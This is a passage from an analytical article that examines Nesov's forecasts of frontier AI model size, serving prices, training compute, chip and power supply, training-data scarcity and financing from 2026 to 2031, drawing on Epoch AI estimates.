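| Gross margin | 88–89% | 70% | 70% |

The 2026 price is what Anthropic charged for Mythos 5, which Nesov assumes is the 10-trillion-parameter model. On these figures, model size grows 140-fold by 2031 while the price only triples.

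The price rises so little partly because the profit margin falls. If the developer kept its 2026 margin, the 2028 model would cost customers about $35 and $175, or 3.5 times as much as Mythos 5. Nesov expects margins to fall because he thinks they are high now only because there aren't enough chips to serve more customers. Even that increase is small for a model 24 times larger. In 2024, Erdil estimated $3,000 per million output tokens for a model with 100 trillion parameters. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from racks that did not exist in 2024.

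The low prices also depend on how people use the model. Nesov assumes that 98 percent of tokens are input and that the operator has already processed most of that input and saved the results. At the 2028 prices, the margin on output alone would be only 34 percent, so customers who mainly want long answers would bring in much less profit.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's margins rose from over 70 percent in April to over 85 percent in July, which agrees with Nesov's estimates. This agreement is some support for his method but weak evidence about the model's size, since a smaller model served less efficiently would have the same margin.

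### Chips and power for the training runs

Under Nesov's assumptions of 40 percent utilization and three-month runs, training the 2027 model requires the equivalent of about 950,000 H100s. The 2028 model requires 3.2 million and the 2031 model 35 million.

Single data centers of the first two sizes are under construction or planned. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s. Epoch expected a site with the equivalent of 1.1 million by July 2026, one with 3.5 million in November 2027 and one with 3.7 million in January 2028.

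A company could therefore train the 2028 model at one site if the site were finished on schedule and the company gave the run nearly every chip there. But the largest planned sites that Epoch links to Anthropic and OpenAI reach only 1.7 million and 2 million by early 2028, so each would have to spread the run over at least two sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

Power may be less restrictive than it seems. According to the research summaries on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the power needed for the largest training runs grows by more than 2x a year, and Nesov's figures grow 2.2x from 2026 to 2030. His 7 gigawatts for 2030 is still a lot. OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, though more than 9 are planned by 2029. Epoch has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

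Chip production may be the tighter limit. In 2025, chipmakers were short of memory and chip-packaging capacity, not processors. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Its supply and cost matter most for very sparse models, because they need so much memory.

Frontier developers have so far grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half. Anthropic has since agreed to rent one of xAI's data centers and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Nesov estimates that developers in such deals pay 2.6 to 4 times the normal long-term rate to get chips early.

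This room for growth will run out. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, so they use about 80 percent within five years. More recent data suggest this will happen sooner. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the world's total also grows at that pace, the two companies reach 80 percent in about three years.

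If the total capacity of the world's chips kept growing 2.5x a year, it would be roughly 100 times as large at the end of 2030 as five years earlier, and Nesov's 2031 run would occupy about 2 percent of it. He projects a slowdown after 2028 because he expects the whole buildout to slow, not because training runs would use up the world's chips.

An older forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, put the largest feasible training run at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a year before Nesov's projection reaches that level.

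### When the text runs out

Nesov assumes that a developer can find 200 trillion different tokens worth training on, perhaps half of them text. Disclosed training sets are much smaller, at 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Common Crawl, an archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including text that developers would filter out. At the best ratio, the 2028 model would need 900 trillion tokens and the 2031 model 3,000 trillion.

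A developer can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about five passes through a dataset worked almost as well as five times as much fresh text, and that up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. In one of their tests, a model trained twice on the better half of a dataset beat a model trained once on all of it, so repeating good text can make sense before adding text of lower quality.

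Their datasets had less than a trillion tokens, and repetition may stop helping sooner with larger ones. One reader of Nesov's work pointed out that a huge dataset already repeats the same ideas in different words. After ten explanations of the Schrödinger equation, ten more may teach a model little physics. Another reader answered that more examples can still teach a model very rare facts and patterns, even if slowly.

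An experiment from May 2026 looked at how a shortage of text changes the best model size. With a twenty-fifth of the ideal amount of text, the lowest loss came from a model five times larger than usual, trained on the text five times over. Nesov turns this into a general rule. If text is short by a factor of k, then

- active parameters = √k × the usual best number
- passes through the text = √k

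If text is short by a factor of k, the model is √k times larger than it ideally would be and trains on √k times fewer tokens, so training compute stays the same. In 2028 text is short by a factor of 4.5, so the model is 2.1 times larger and trains on all the text 2.1 times. In 2031 the factor is 15, and both numbers are 3.9. The experiment used only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, so Nesov is extrapolating its result over nine to ten orders of magnitude.

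Under the scaling formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, a model 2.1 times too large wastes roughly 18 percent of its training compute, and one 3.9 times too large wastes roughly 47 percent. The true losses would be higher, because these estimates count repeated text as new. The shortage of text also more than doubles the arithmetic the 2028 model does per token when it runs.

### Who will pay

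Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of current chips rents for about $15.6 billion a year on multi-year contracts. He expects a leading developer to have 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which would cost $156 billion a year, and 40 gigawatts at the end of 2030, which would cost $624 billion a year.

The first figure is in line with recent spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and that this spending is growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $160 billion in one more year. Reaching $624 billion from there would require growth of only 1.6x a year, but paying for the compute alone would take 13 times the annualized revenue Anthropic had in May 2026.

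Borrowing can let AI companies build computing capacity before they earn the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and another $15.2 billion pays for data centers. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

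The terms of the debt make that conclusion less reassuring for later years. The chipmaker Broadcom backs $30 billion of the loan for the chips, and Google supports the rent on the data centers. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the chips without a guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed part. Much larger buildouts would require much larger guarantees from companies whose income also depends on the AI boom.

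The cloud companies also have little room left to increase spending out of current income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch put total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once frontier developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require this spending to more than double annually. Two doublings would bring it to about $4 trillion a year. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI begins to speed up the whole economy.

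Demand is strong enough at present. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending is not buying enough compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4x a year, while token use grows about 10x. These demand figures are rough because they mix large and small models, and a better small model can replace a large one.

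Epoch's supply estimate also suggests how few people could use a very large model. The world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could together generate about 6 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters, on typical coding prompts. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters needs 40 times as much arithmetic per token, so if arithmetic is the limit, the same chips could generate only about 150 million tokens a second. That is less than the 200 million at the low end of Epoch's range for demand from programmers alone.

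Growth in supply helps less if models grow too. At 3.4x a year, capacity rises almost 12-fold in two years, but a model with six times the active parameters would use up most of the increase, leaving about twice as many tokens. Epoch more recently measured faster growth, 4.6x in a year, in capacity for long coding and agent tasks. Two years at that rate would allow 3.5 times as many tokens with the larger model, still far below a hundredfold growth in use. Operators would have to raise prices or, as Epoch expects, keep the largest models for the most valuable work and use smaller ones for the rest.

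### Smaller steps after 2028

Nesov estimates that the 2028 model will have about 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 model. Training compute grows 15-fold and higher sparsity doubles its value, which would give a 30-fold gain, but the shortage of text reduces this to about 20-fold. From 2028 to 2031, he expects a gain of about sevenfold, two-thirds as large on a logarithmic scale, because training compute grows only 11-fold, sparsity stays the same and text becomes scarcer.

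| | 2026 to 2028 | 2028 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 15x | 11x |
| Growth in effective compute | 20x | 7x |
| The same, per year | 4.5x | 1.9x |
| Steps like the one from Opus to Mythos 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The last row uses Nesov's estimate that Mythos 5 had six times the effective compute of recent Opus models. By his figures, developers can take about three more steps of that size by 2031, with more than half of that progress coming by 2028. He expects the 2028 model to exceed Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 exceeds Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 15 points on Epoch's index. The gain from 2028 to 2031 would be about 11 points, over three years instead of two.

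In 2025, he had made a more pessimistic argument based on money alone. The cost of the largest training systems was growing 2.35x a year, which would take it from about $5 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more useful by then. If spending stopped growing, compute would increase only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth he expected from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

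Several people replied that this was too pessimistic. One objection was that chipmakers' profits make up a large part of the cost and would shrink in a slower market. Nesov calculated that removing them entirely would save less than three years, and only once. Another commenter started from chip production and expected growth of 1.56x a year, which moved the date from 2050 to about 2045. A third objection implied a worse outlook, because rising sales pay for some of the research that improves chips, so slower sales growth would also slow that improvement.

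Spending in 2026 has weakened the case for a sudden stop. Nesov now projects that training compute will keep growing 2.2x a year from 2028 to 2031, well above 1.4x. Epoch AI also expects slower growth but sees no reason for progress to stop suddenly in 2029, since even constant spending adds chips every year and developers can keep learning from a fixed amount of compute.

Models may also produce their own training data. One commenter described a cycle in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable, the model writes correct solutions, and a new base model is trained on them before further reinforcement learning. This should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In most other subjects, the model would have to run experiments or test products to check its answers.

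Better methods could offset more of the slowdown than any of this. Nesov's figures assume no improvement in methods apart from sparsity. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 13-fold annually until 2028 and 6-fold afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, progress then slows by about a third, whereas without better methods it slows by more than half. But if Forethought is right that most improvements in pretraining depend on growing scale, methods will also improve more slowly once growth in compute slows.
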